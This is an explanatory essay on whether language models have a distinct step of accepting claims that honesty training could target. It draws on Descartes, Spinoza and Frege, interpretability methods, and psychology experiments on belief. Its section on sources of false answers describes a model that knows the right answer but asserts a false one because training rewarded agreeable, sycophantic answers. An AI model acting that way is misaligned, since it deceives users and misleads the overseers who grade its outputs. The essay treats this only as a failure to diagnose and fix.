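# Whether language models have a separable assent step that honesty training could target

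## Entertaining a claim, accepting it and asserting it

Assent is the step, if there is one, from understanding a claim to accepting it as true. Descartes held that we first understand a claim and then accept it, whereas Spinoza held that understanding a claim already involves accepting it. The dispute now has practical importance because developers try to train language models to state only what they take to be true. If taking a claim to be true is a distinct event inside a model, honesty training might target that event directly. If it isn't, the training has to work on something else, such as what the model has learned or how it phrases its answers.

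The false sentence "The capital of France is London" can appear in a chatbot's conversations in at least five ways. A user may state it as fact. A user may write "Suppose the capital of France is London" and ask where foreign ambassadors to France would live. A teacher may quote it from a pupil's homework and ask for help with the marking. The model may write a story in which a character says it. Or the model may give it as its own answer when someone asks for the capital of France.

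The sentence has the same meaning each time, and it is false each time. Philosophers call this shared meaning the proposition, or the content. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, remarked that people can affirm, deny, doubt, ask about or merely express a proposition, and that it "does not thereby become a different proposition".

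A person can think a thought, judge it to be true, or assert it. The German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished these acts in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*. He described judgement as inwardly recognising that a thought is true, and assertion as communicating that recognition. He also wrote in 1897 that "we can think without making a judgement". Here, entertaining a thought means thinking it without judging it to be true, and assent means what Frege called judgement.

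His best evidence comes from conditionals. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" asserts the whole conditional without saying whether it is raining. Yet "it is raining" must mean the same thing in the conditional as it does on its own. Otherwise nobody could add the statement "It is raining" and conclude that there are umbrella salesmen in the street. So the same content can occur without being asserted, and asserting it must involve something more than the content itself.

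Grammar alone doesn't make an utterance an assertion. In an example from an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a person says "The curfew tolls the knell of parting day" for its poetry and asserts nothing about curfews. A puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore raised in 1942 helps show what assertion adds. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true, since it can rain without a given person knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) imagine a speaker, Robin, who reads the line "It is raining" off a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it. On the usual explanation, which they adopt, this isn't odd because a speaker vouches for her own belief in something when she asserts it, but not when she reads it aloud. The same explanation accounts for lying, in which a speaker vouches for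 a belief she doesn't have.

These distinctions separate the five encounters with the London sentence. The user who states it as fact asserts it and presumably assents to it, while the user who supposes it does neither. The teacher only quotes the pupil's assertion. The dinner guest asserts the sentence within the story, but the author does not vouch for it. The model puts the sentence forward as true only when it gives it as its own answer. In all five cases, though, the model has to represent the proposition to respond sensibly.

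Philosophers still argue about whether a model can assert anything, as Zheng and colleagues note, but for most purposes the weaker term *endorse* is enough. A model endorses a claim if it gives the claim in answer to a direct question and continues to rely on it in later reasoning, outside any story or supposition. For example, a model that endorsed the claim that London is the capital of France would answer "the Thames" if asked, without any prior context, which river runs through the French capital. A model that had only supposed the claim would give that answer only while the supposition was in force.

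None of this shows that assent is a separate part of anyone's psychology. Frege insisted that logic does not study how people actually think, and theories of belief differ on whether a separate assent step should exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a representational view, on which a person believes something if a representation of it plays the right role in their thinking. Philosophers sometimes picture this as a "belief box" that a representation must be in, rather than just somewhere in the mind, to count as a belief. Assent would then be whatever puts it there. On the rival dispositional view, to believe something is to have certain tendencies, such as agreeing when asked, being surprised if it turns out false and acting as though it were true. A model could have all of those tendencies without any component that produces them. So failing to find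 an assent step would count against the representational picture of how models believe things, but would leave open whether they believe anything.

### Three sources of a false answer

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France and it answers "London". One possible reason is that the model lacks the fact. That is unlikely for France but common for a minor medieval duchy. Nothing in the model connects the duchy with any city, so the model produces a plausible name. The remedy is to supply the fact or get the model to report that it lacks it.

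The model may also have the right fact but accept the wrong claim anyway, perhaps because the user asserted it earlier in the conversation or because a batch of training documents kept repeating it. Teaching the model more geography would help little in this case. The way it comes to accept claims needs repair.

A model may also accept that Paris is the capital of France but output "London" because the user seemed to want that answer and earlier training had rewarded agreeable answers. The model knows and accepts the right answer in this case, so the remedy is to bring what it asserts into line with what it accepts.

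Only this last failure is dishonest. Honesty means asserting only what one takes to be true, while accuracy means being right. A model that repeats an outdated textbook it takes to be correct is honest but inaccurate. A model can also be accurate but dishonest, if it tries to deceive and says something true by mistake.

All these failures can produce the same word, which is a problem for anyone training a model. A grader who sees only "London" marks it wrong whatever the cause. The correction might then teach the model the fact, teach it to keep quiet, or teach it to guess what the grader thinks. A separate assent step would matter because it would give developers a way to tell these failures apart, and perhaps a place to intervene.

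Belief comes in degrees, which complicates these distinctions. Philosophers commonly put degrees of belief on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), so someone who thinks a claim is three times as likely to be true as false has a degree of belief of 0.75. A model's calibration is how closely its confidence matches how often its answers are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about obscure duchies, gives each answer a confidence of 40 per cent, and gets 40 of them right. Its calibration on these questions is perfect, even though 60 of its answers are wrong.

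If the same model abstains, or declines to answer, whenever its confidence falls below 50 per cent, it gives none of its 60 wrong answers and none of its 40 right ones, but its knowledge of duchies does not change. Whether its original answers were honest depends partly on their wording. "Possibly this town, at about 40 per cent" reports the model's confidence fairly, while the bare name of the town suggests a belief that the model may well not have.

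Accepting a claim may take more than high confidence in it, as a lottery puzzle discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests. Someone with a ticket in a large, fair lottery can be 99.99 per cent sure of losing and still regard the matter as open, yet believe that their son is at school with rather less confidence. Not everyone shares this intuition. If it is right, no level of confidence amounts to acceptance by itself, and even a perfectly calibrated model's confidence in a claim might not determine whether it accepts that claim.

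### The parts of a model

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each position in the text there is a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, give the arithmetic. Leaving out some rescaling, if *h* is the stream as it enters a layer, then

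*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*<sub>new</sub> = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

The attention sublayer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, which is how the last word of "The capital of France is" can receive information about France. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer transforms the information at each position separately, and often retrieves stored facts. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. In this example, "Paris" should have the highest probability.

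Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the attention heads and MLP sublayers have contributed. All these parts read from the same stream, so researchers can also study a single direction in it across layers, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) points out. This makes it easy to picture one version of the assent hypothesis, in which some layers write in the proposition and another component adds a mark that amounts to "true". If so, one could remove the mark and leave the proposition. But every later layer reads the altered stream, so removing the mark may also change what those layers add.

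Training sets the weights, which are the numbers inside all these parts. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. If the text has "London" after "The capital of France is", pretraining makes "London" more likely there, whether the writer was mistaken, joking or writing a character's dialogue. The sentence isn't labeled as sincere or insincere, so a model can learn the difference only indirectly, from how the text around jokes differs from the text around statements in reference works.

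Finetuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores usually depend on the model's output, so a well-phrased answer can score highly even if the model doesn't accept what it asserts. Barez and colleagues list sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, among the behaviours that arise during finetuning.

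### Looking inside and intervening

Researchers in this field mainly use four methods. Probing fits a simple classifier to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) to test whether they carry some piece of information. It shows only correlation. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to measure how the output changes, which can show that the vector's direction has a causal influence. Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average, to test whether a behaviour depends on that component. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one text into a run on another to test whether that activation causes the difference between the two outputs.

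*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates patching with an experiment by Meng and colleagues on where a model looks up facts. The model first completes a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle". The experimenters then add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle". Next they restore the original activations, one place at a time, and record how much of that probability returns. The most notable recovery comes from the early MLP sublayers at the tokens of the name and from later attention at the end of the sentence. The model seems to retrieve the fact at the name and then carry it to the end of the sentence, where it predicts the answer.

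Probes deserve the most caution. A probe may detect that a statement is false even when the model doesn't use that information, so Barez and colleagues treat probing mainly as a source of hypotheses. The causal methods also have limitations. If ablating a component changes nothing, a duplicate elsewhere may have taken over. A steering vector can disturb several things at once, or produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Patching results depend on the experimenter's choice of text pair and output measure, so *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats the advice to read them as evidence of a causal contribution under one particular set-up.

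It is harder to show that a component affects only endorsement than to show that it has some effect on it. Many interventions will stop a model from saying "London", including any that damage its knowledge of geography. Barez and colleagues propose a measure called specificity, which is the size of an intervention's effect on the target behaviour divided by the total of its effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. Suppose that ablating one head lowers a model's endorsement of false claims by 30 percentage points and its recall of facts by 10. The specificity is 30/(30 + 10), or 0.75. A component that affected only assent would score 1, but so would one with other functions if the experimenter left out the control behaviours that ablating it damages.

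The controls therefore have to check that, after the intervention, the model still represents the claim and retains its knowledge about France, Paris and London. Paraphrasing the claim, translating it or working out what would follow from it could show that the model still represents it. The question is then whether a model contains any component, such as a head, an MLP sublayer or a direction in the residual stream, that changes whether the model endorses a claim without changing what it represents or its knowledge.

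## What Descartes and Spinoza said about judgment, and how to test it in a model

Descartes thought that human minds contain a component of this kind, which he called the will. He arrived at it by asking how he could make mistakes if God made him and would not deceive him, as he had concluded by the Fourth Meditation of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641).

Descartes held that judging takes two faculties. The understanding presents ideas but neither affirms nor denies them, so it can't be mistaken. The will affirms, denies or abstains. He thought his understanding was limited and his will unlimited, so he could affirm things he didn't understand, and he traced all his errors to this. His example is whether the mind and the body are one thing or two. At this stage of the book he has no reason to favour either answer, so he ought not to judge. Even a correct guess would be a misuse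 of the will, because he would have reached the truth only by chance.

Descartes thought the will has little choice about accepting some ideas. When he noticed that he must exist in order to wonder whether anything exists, he could not help judging this true. But when an idea was only a probable conjecture, knowing that was enough to let him judge the opposite.

Descartes also writes in the Fourth Meditation that God could have kept him from error by giving him clear knowledge of every question he would ever consider, or by fixing in his memory a resolution never to judge without such knowledge. Developers can similarly teach a model more facts or train it to abstain. Descartes hoped to acquire the habit of abstaining through practice, but this can only work if he can have a thought in mind without accepting it.

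Philosophers had long assumed that people can consider a claim without believing it. Mandelbaum (2014), in *Thinking is Believing*, traces this assumption back at least to the Stoics. They held that the mind first receives an impression and then gives or withholds its assent.

### Spinoza's winged horse

In *Ethics* (1677), Spinoza denied both that the will is free and that it is separate from the understanding. Proposition 48 of Part II denies free will on the grounds that each act of will has a cause, which has its own cause, and so on to infinity. A language model could fit this description and still have a separate assent component, because a component doesn't have to be free to be separate. Proposition 49, the relevant one here, holds that the mind affirms and denies only what its ideas already affirm and deny.

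Spinoza's proof uses a triangle. Nobody can affirm that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles without having the idea of a triangle. Conversely, he claims, nobody can have the idea of a triangle without this affirmation. The affirmation is therefore part of the idea, and since he picked the example at random, he concludes that the same is true of every affirmation. This last step is hard to accept, because the sum of the angles follows from what a triangle is, but being the capital of France doesn't follow from the idea of Paris.

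Spinoza considers the objection that judging must be separate from perceiving, since people can imagine a winged horse without granting that one exists. He replies that a child who imagines a winged horse and has nothing else in mind will take it to be there, because the child has no thought that rules it out. "What is perceiving a winged horse other than affirming wings of the horse?" he asks. Adults can imagine the horse without believing in it because they have other ideas that exclude it or make them doubt it. On this view, suspending judgement is also a perception, in which people notice that their grasp of something is inadequate.

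Spinoza thought his opponents treated ideas as "mute pictures on a panel", to which the mind must add a verdict. Descartes had written in the Third Meditation that ideas are like pictures of things and that an affirmation includes something more. Spinoza also said that some people confuse ideas with words, and so think they can affirm something contrary to what they are aware of when they are only saying it. A model that accepts "Paris" but outputs "London" would not contradict his view, because only its words would have changed.

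In *Two Puzzles Concerning Spinoza's Conception of Belief*, Justin Steinberg defends a reading that explains how an adult's other ideas can prevent belief in the winged horse. On this reading, every idea has some power to produce belief, and a person believes the stronger of two incompatible ideas. Spinoza's example is the sun, which looks about 200 feet away even to people who know its true distance. They still have the idea of a nearby sun, but their idea of its true distance is stronger, so they make no error.

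Steinberg separates this power from an idea's power to move people to act. Someone may believe that a glass of clear liquid is water and still refuse to drink it, because the thought of turpentine is so repellent. He suggests measuring the strength of a belief by how steadily a person affirms it over time. This is a reason not to infer a model's beliefs from a single answer.

### Does Frege's point refute Spinoza?

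Peter Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, gave the name "the Frege point" to Frege's observation that the same content can occur with or without being asserted. This seems to conflict with Spinoza's view that affirmation is part of the thought itself. Someone who says "If London is the capital of France, the ambassadors live there" has the thought that London is the capital of France but doesn't affirm it.

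Geach suggested that a thought might be an affirmation unless it occurs inside a more complicated thought. Embedding it would then remove the affirmation but leave its content the same. He thought this might be compatible with Frege's point, but said that if he had to choose between them, he would keep Frege's point.

Whether he has to choose depends on what Spinoza meant. Rauzy (2021), in *Leibniz on the Frege Point*, distinguishes a weaker reading from a stronger one. On the weaker reading, people believe whatever thought has their attention unless something in the context prevents it, and an "if" could prevent it. On the stronger reading, which Rauzy attributes to the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, having an idea already means believing it. Frege's point does count against the stronger reading, unless people briefly believe the "if" clause while working out what it means.

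Logic can't exclude that possibility, because Frege's point is about what sentences mean, not what happens in a reader's head. His point refutes the view that acceptance is part of a sentence's meaning, but we need experiments on people or models to find out whether an "if" prevents acceptance or only reverses it.

Geach also points out that adding "it is true that" to a sentence doesn't make it an assertion, because those words can occur in an "if" clause too. Someone who says "If it is true that London is the capital, the ambassadors live there" hasn't asserted that London is the capital. Similarly, a model's activations might contain a mark that means "true" as part of something the model is only supposing. The mark would amount to assent only if it made the model rely on the claim.

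### The modern Spinozan theory

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert revived Spinoza's view around 1990, and Mandelbaum developed it into a theory with four claims:

1. People cannot consider a claim before believing it. Merely having the thought raises their confidence in it, roughly to the level at which it could affect their behaviour.
2. Accepting and rejecting use different mental systems, so tiredness or distraction may affect one more than the other.
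3. Accepting is automatic. Rejecting takes effort and can only follow acceptance.
4. Negating a thought partly consists in rejecting it. To understand "Paris is not in Spain", people first have to form, and so believe, the thought that Paris is in Spain.

Mandelbaum contrasts this with what he calls the Cartesian theory, which holds that people can consider a claim before they accept it, and that accepting and rejecting are both active and result from the same process.

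An obvious objection is that people can think of absurd things without believing them. Mandelbaum's example is the idea that dogs are made out of paper. He replies that people can't observe their beliefs directly and mostly infer them from their behaviour and from what seems reasonable. On his account, someone who considers this idea quickly judges that dogs are not made of paper and reports only that judgement. The belief that they are made of paper remains, but is much weaker.

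To make this plausible, Mandelbaum describes Fred, a thin man who thinks he has a beer gut until his friends convince him otherwise. Fred now sincerely denies having one, yet he winces at beer commercials and buys baggy shirts. He is a good example of someone who believes something he would deny. But Fred thinks he sees a beer gut every day, so we can learn little from his case about a thought that someone has once and dismisses. Mandelbaum concedes that the belief about paper dogs would have little chance to affect behaviour before the person denies it, so his theory is hardest to test on such passing thoughts, where it is also most surprising.

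The fourth claim also has a problem because, as Geach pointed out, people can use a negation without rejecting anything. Someone who says "If Paris is not the capital, the guidebook is wrong" may be quite sure that Paris is the capital. Mandelbaum could reply that understanding the sentence still involves a brief, unconscious rejection. That would save the claim, but rejection would then be only a step in processing language, which is different from disbelieving something.

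In experiments, distracted people tend to remember statements as true even when they were marked as false. The theory's supporters conclude that people accepted the statements at once and that distraction stopped them from rejecting them. In *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief*, Peters (2017) replies that people might stay neutral about a statement until the distraction overwhelms them and causes them to accept it.

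Mandelbaum considers and rejects another possibility, that people follow a rule of thumb to accept what they are told. He argues that people can usually set such rules aside when they learn that the rules don't apply, whereas automatic belief seems to persist even then. Developers could hope to train a model out of a habit of accepting claims, but if understanding a claim required accepting it, they could only train the model to reject the claim afterwards.

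Steinberg (2022), in *Spinoza's Dynamic Theory of Mind in the 21st Century*, gives a "highly qualified" yes to the question of whether Spinoza himself was a Spinozan in this sense. Spinoza treats acceptance as the starting point, but he explains doubt and disbelief by other, stronger ideas, with no separate system for rejection. This gives a third account to test, in which ideas compete and neither acceptance nor rejection has its own mechanism.

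### Rival predictions

The three accounts differ on what happens when someone understands a claim. Mandelbaum derives most of the predictions for the Cartesian and Spinozan accounts, and the predictions for the competing-ideas account follow from Steinberg's reading.

| | Cartesian account | Spinozan account | Competing ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default state | Undecided | Accepted | Accepted, unless a stronger contrary idea is already active |
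| Order | Understanding, then acceptance or rejection | Understanding with acceptance, then possibly rejection | No fixed order between acceptance and rejection |
| Cost of rejecting | Same as accepting | Higher than accepting | Depends on the strength of the contrary idea |
| Effect of disruption after understanding | Claim stays undecided | Claim stays accepted | Claim gains strength only if the contrary idea loses it |

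Peters's alternative starts from an undecided state, as the Cartesian account does, but predicts acceptance under disruption, as the Spinozan account does. Finding acceptance under disruption therefore doesn't show by itself whether the default state is undecided or accepting.

### Four tests for a model

These predictions suggest four tests of whether a model has a separable assent step: dissociation, order, selective intervention and generality.

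A model passes the dissociation test if its endorsement of a claim can change while the content it represents stays the same. Experimenters could put "The capital of France is London" in a user's confident message, in a supposition and in a pupil's homework. Each time, they would check that the model still represents the claim, then ask it, outside any supposition, which river runs through the French capital. The model passes if its answer varies across these contexts but its representation of the claim does not. Passing is necessary for a separate assent step but is weak evidence of one, since all three accounts allow adults to think of a winged horse without ending up believing that it exists.

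The order test checks whether the model represents a claim before accepting or rejecting it. The Cartesian account predicts that activations at some layers will encode the claim but contain nothing that predicts whether the model will endorse it. The Spinozan account predicts that the activations for a false claim will at first resemble those for an accepted one, and that signs of rejection will appear only in later layers.

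Another test is to vary whether a warning comes before or after a false statement. In "The capital of France is London. That is false", the warning can't alter the vectors at "London", because attention brings in information only from earlier positions. Any correction has to happen later. Putting the warning first is more informative. In "The next sentence is false. The capital of France is London", a Cartesian model could use the warning to withhold acceptance. If the activations at "London" still showed the signs of acceptance found with true statements, and these signs disappeared only later, that would favour the Spinozan account.

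Selective intervention separates the accounts most sharply, because each predicts a different result from removing a component:

- On the Cartesian account, removing the assent component should leave the model undecided. It would neither affirm that Paris is the capital nor deny that London is, though it could still translate both claims.
- On the Spinozan account, removing the rejection component should make the model accept false claims and leave its acceptance of true ones alone. No intervention should remove acceptance while leaving understanding intact. Mandelbaum makes the same prediction about brain damage: some patients should be unable to reject claims, but none should understand claims and be unable to believe them.
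- If ideas compete, the model should come to accept "London" when experimenters weaken its knowledge that Paris is the capital. But that intervention changes what the model knows, so it would fail the controls for a separate assent step.

Peters's objection applies here too. Damage might make a model agree with everything, even if it had no tendency to accept claims before. Experimenters can compare the result with the effect of random damage of the same size. They can also word some questions so that a model that accepts the claim has to answer "no", which would expose a habit of saying "yes".

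The generality test is whether the same component handles assent across topics, formats and personas. It should work for capitals, drug doses and arithmetic, in true-or-false questions and open-ended answers, and when the model speaks as itself or as a character. Spinoza denied that people have a general faculty of this kind. He thought "the will" was only a name for what particular affirmations have in common, much as "stone-ness" is a name for what stones have in common. He wrote that the affirmation in the idea of a circle differs from the one in the idea of a triangle as much as the two ideas differ.

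A different mechanism for each topic would therefore fit Spinoza's view, while a single mechanism for all topics would fit Descartes's. Finding a pattern that accepted claims share would not settle the question, because Spinoza also thought affirmations had something in common. To support Descartes, researchers would also have to show that changing the pattern changes whether the model endorses a claim, including on topics they had not used to find the pattern.

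A model that gives different answers in different personas could still have a separable assent step. Bongiorno (2021), in *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions*, describes the view that people store beliefs in separate clusters, so someone can believe a claim in one context and its opposite in another. A model might likewise accept different claims in each persona, with one assent component serving them all. It might also just be role-playing. To distinguish these cases, we can test whether the same intervention changes what the model relies on in each persona, and not only what it says in character.

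### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A later layer doesn't represent more effort. Mandelbaum says that rejecting is hard because the step from accepting to rejecting is optional, not because it comes second. Obligatory steps, he says, are as effortless as a reflex. In the standard transformer described earlier, every token passes through every layer whether the claim is true or false, so by Mandelbaum's criterion a rejection in a late layer would be effortless. The reasoning that some models write out before they answer is a closer counterpart to optional effort, because a model can write more or less of it and each extra token requires another pass through the layers.

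Distraction has no obvious counterpart either. A person who listens for a tone while reading has less attention left for the text. A model with a fixed forward pass (one run through its layers) performs the same operations however hard the question is. Adding an unrelated puzzle to the prompt may make its answers worse, but not necessarily by using up a resource that rejection requires. Adding noise or removing a component is more like an injury than a distraction. The prediction about disruption is therefore the hardest in the table to apply to models.

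A model could also accept a claim at two different times, either when it reads the claim in a prompt or when it is trained on it. People who believe a claim when they read it may still believe it a week later. But reading a claim in a prompt changes a model's activations and not its weights, so the effect normally ends with the conversation unless an external system stores it. Training on the claim changes the weights and can affect every later conversation. A model might be able to consider a claim in a prompt without endorsing it, yet come to endorse the same claim if enough training documents repeat it. It would then fit the Cartesian account when prompted and look more Spinozan in training, and an experiment that used only prompts would miss the difference.

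## Experiments on whether people believe what they understand

Psychologists took up Spinoza's view of belief largely because of experiments by Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues around 1990. The view is hard to test because the Cartesian and Spinozan accounts usually predict the same final answer. Someone with time to think about a false claim will end up rejecting it, whether or not they accepted it at first.

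*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) illustrates the problem with two libraries. In the first, the librarian puts a red tag on every work of fiction and a blue tag on every work of nonfiction. In the second, the librarian saves time by tagging only the fiction. Both systems work equally well once the librarians have finished with every book. But if a new novel arrives and something keeps the librarian from reading it, the missing tag shows that the book is unread in the first library and makes it look like nonfiction in the second. The Cartesian mind resembles the first library and the Spinozan mind the second, so the experimenters tried to interrupt people after they had understood a claim but before they had finished judging it.

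### Invented words

Thirty-five students at the University of Texas took part in what they thought was a study of how travellers pick up a language. A screen showed them 28 statements about Hopi words, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", for eight seconds each. The words were nonsense, so nobody could judge a statement from what they already knew. After a pause, the screen showed the label "true", the label "false" or no label. On some trials a tone sounded 0.75 seconds after the label, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. Later the computer asked questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" The students could answer "true", "false", "no information" (if they had seen the statement without a label) or "never seen".

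The interruption made little difference to how often students correctly identified true statements (55 per cent without it, 58 per cent with it), but it reduced their accuracy on false statements from 55 to 35 per cent. They mistook false statements for true ones more often when interrupted (33 per cent, up from 21), but mistook true statements for false ones slightly less often (17 per cent, down from 22).

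This asymmetry seemed to support Spinoza's view. If the tone had only made labels harder to remember, students should have done worse on both kinds of statement. If it had only made them more inclined to answer "true", they should have done clearly better on the true statements.

This evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages, though. Each student saw only two interrupted false statements, or 70 for the whole group, so the rise from 21 to 33 per cent amounts to about eight answers. The increase also narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.067), although the overall difference between true and false statements met it (p = 0.028). Correct answers fell by 20 percentage points, but "true" answers rose by only 12. The other eight points went to "no information" or "never seen", and "no information" is roughly what we would expect from someone who remained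 undecided.

Gilbert and colleagues considered whether the students were guessing "true" when they weren't sure. The test included nine statements that the students had never seen. They wrongly called 8 per cent of these false and only 3 per cent true, so they leaned towards "false" when guessing. They also answered questions about interrupted statements no more slowly than questions about the others (4.2 seconds on average, against 4.9), which suggests that they felt no less certain.

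Neither check rules out guessing based on familiarity. Someone who remembers the sentence about twyrins but has forgotten its label may feel that it is true because it is familiar, while a sentence they have never seen may feel false. People could act on such a feeling quickly.

### Warnings that come first

A Cartesian mind that knows in advance that a claim is false should be able to withhold acceptance. To test this, Gilbert and colleagues showed 20 women a video of 16 smiling men and told them that some of the men were happy and others were sad but pretending to be happy. The word "true" or "false" appeared before or after each face, and on some trials the women also had to say whether a tone was high or low.

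Interruption again affected only the false cases. Correct answers about false smiles fell from 65 to 35 per cent, while those about true smiles went from 60 to 65 per cent. The pattern was similar whether the label came before or after the face. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people may be unable to prepare themselves to disbelieve something.

This experiment gives only limited support for that conclusion. Only 18 of the women provided usable data, and each saw just one interrupted false smile with the warning first and one with the warning afterwards, so only a large difference between the two would have been detectable. The timing is also a problem for the Spinozan interpretation. When the warning came first, the tone followed the face, so the women had already spent three seconds looking at a smile they knew was false. They should have had time to reject it. The tone may instead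 have prevented them from storing the label with the face.

Spinozans also cite an older study by Wegner and colleagues (1985), which Peters describes. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received feedback after each attempt. The experimenters had told them beforehand that the feedback would be false, but the participants' later estimates of how well they had done still matched it. Peters replies that they may have forgotten to apply the warning, or that the task may have moved too fast for them to keep it in mind.

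### Reading without judging

Gilbert and colleagues' third experiment used no interruption. Thirty students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, for example that it has white fur. They then saw statements about glarks and, for each one, either judged whether it was true or just read it as fast as they could. They later judged some of the speed-read statements, about ten seconds after reading them.

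Students judged a false statement, such as "Glarks have brown fur", less accurately if they had speed-read it first (75.5 per cent, down from 83.1). They judged true statements more accurately after speed-reading them (95.9 per cent, up from 91.6). By contrast, students who had already judged a false statement once were more accurate the second time. Gilbert and colleagues inferred that people store a statement as true when they read it and can correct this only by judging it.

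Peters objects that these students were under time pressure, so the result may not apply to people who read at leisure. Familiarity could also explain the result. A student who has just read about brown fur may find the idea familiar and take that as a sign that it is true. A student who has judged the same statement finds it just as familiar but can also remember having answered "no".

### Crime reports

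Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, tested whether false claims affect decisions as well as memory. Participants acted as judges and read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime seem more serious and the other less serious. The text moved across a screen, and during the false statements half the participants also had to watch a stream of digits and press a button whenever a 5 appeared. Everyone then recommended a prison term for each offender. Marsh and Yang (2017) note that real judges may hear a similar mixture of true and false statements.

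The false statements influenced the distracted participants much more than the undistracted ones. Distracted participants recommended longer prison terms, and rated the offenders as more dangerous and dislikeable, when the red text made a crime sound worse than when it made a crime sound milder. They also misremembered more of the red statements as true, but their memory for the black ones was no worse. In another experiment, time pressure had a similar effect on how much participants liked a college student they had read about.

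The prison terms are better evidence of acceptance than the memory tests, because a habit of answering "true" can't lengthen a prison term. Relying on a claim in later reasoning is also part of what it means to endorse it. Still, a claim can influence a decision without being believed. If a red sentence said that the robber had threatened a child, a reader might feel hostile towards him while knowing the sentence was false. Similarly, Steinberg describes a person who believes a glass contains water but can't drink it because they are thinking of turpentine.

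Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, repeated the experiment in Brussels. Distraction had a very large effect on prison terms in the original (f = 0.68; psychologists usually call 0.4 large), and they calculated that 12 participants would be enough to detect it again. In their first experiment, 74 participants heard recorded reports in which one speaker read the true statements and another read the false ones. Half had to count forms of the French verb *avoir* ("to have") while listening. The second experiment, with 43 participants, stayed close to the original, using coloured text and a digit task.

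Both experiments found that false statements influenced people's judgements, but neither found that distraction increased this influence. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between how harshly participants judged the offender whose crime the false statements made sound worse and the offender whose crime they made sound milder.

| | Distracted | Not distracted |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded reports | 0.48 | 0.57 |
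| Written reports | 1.35 | 1.00 |

Participants in both groups also misremembered false statements as true more often than the reverse.

People were influenced by false claims even when they could give them their full attention. This seems to support Spinoza, but Gilbert's argument depended on distraction preventing rejection. If people make the same errors without distraction, the cause may lie elsewhere. Pantazi and colleagues think the cause is probably memory, because people remember what a statement says but forget whether it was labelled true or false. Someone could then reject a claim on first reading it and come to believe it later.

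A defender of Gilbert could reply that the second experiment was too small to rule out a more modest effect of distraction. Its distracted participants also responded correctly on only 18 per cent of the digit trials, so they may have largely ignored that task. But the distraction did have some effect, because it generally worsened their memory for the reports.

Pantazi and colleagues then used equal numbers of true and false statements. The bias remained, so it didn't depend on most of the statements being true. But when they presented the statements one at a time, each with its label underneath, instead of in a story, participants mistook false statements for true ones no more often than the reverse. If understanding a claim always involved accepting it, it would be odd for the format to matter this much. Pantazi and colleagues suggest that a list may make it easier to remember each statement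 with its label, or that a story makes its statements seem more believable because they fit together.

### Prior knowledge and plausibility

Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, object that Gilbert's statements were unrelated to anything his participants knew. A person who learns that "A twyrin is a doctor" is false still has no idea what a twyrin is. But people can compare most false claims they meet in ordinary life with what they already believe.

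Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) tested whether it matters how informative a statement is when false. If it is false that a man owns any shoes, for instance, that suggests a fairly definite picture of him. They found that interruption made people worse at remembering that a statement was false only when its falsity was uninformative. A Spinozan could reply that people accept the informative statements too, but quickly replace them with something more memorable, such as the thought of a barefoot man. Even then, Gilbert's asymmetry would depend partly on how easily people can store the alternative.

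Vorms and colleagues (2022) repeated the invented-word experiment with some plausible claims and some implausible ones. The bias towards "true" did not extend to the implausible claims, which interrupted participants tended to treat as false. This is hard to explain if people initially accept every claim and interruption keeps them from rejecting it. Marsh and Yang similarly report that people tolerate errors less as the errors become more blatant.

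Richter and colleagues used claims on which people already had firm views, such as "Soft soap is edible". Distracting people while they read these claims did not lead them to accept the false ones. To test whether people had accepted the false claims while reading and then answered the later questions from general knowledge, Richter and colleagues added new claims to the test and varied how long people had to answer. As Peters explains, having less time made answers about the new claims worse but only moderately affected answers about claims people had already read under distraction. This suggests that people had rejected the false claims when they first read them.

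In a further pair of experiments, Richter and colleagues showed people three-word sentences one word at a time, each for 300 to 600 milliseconds. They only had to say whether a word was spelled correctly. They were slower and made more mistakes when they had to answer "yes" after a false sentence or "no" after a true one. They had no reason to consider whether the sentences were true, but seem to have done so anyway. Richter and colleagues call this the epistemic Stroop effect, after the Stroop test, in which people struggle to name the ink colour of a word like "red" when it is printed in blue.

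These results count strongly against the claim that rejection always takes effort. They don't settle whether acceptance comes first, since people might accept a sentence for a fraction of a second and then reject it without effort. A Spinozan can fall back on this view, but only by giving up the prediction that made the theory testable, that interrupting people should leave them believing false claims.

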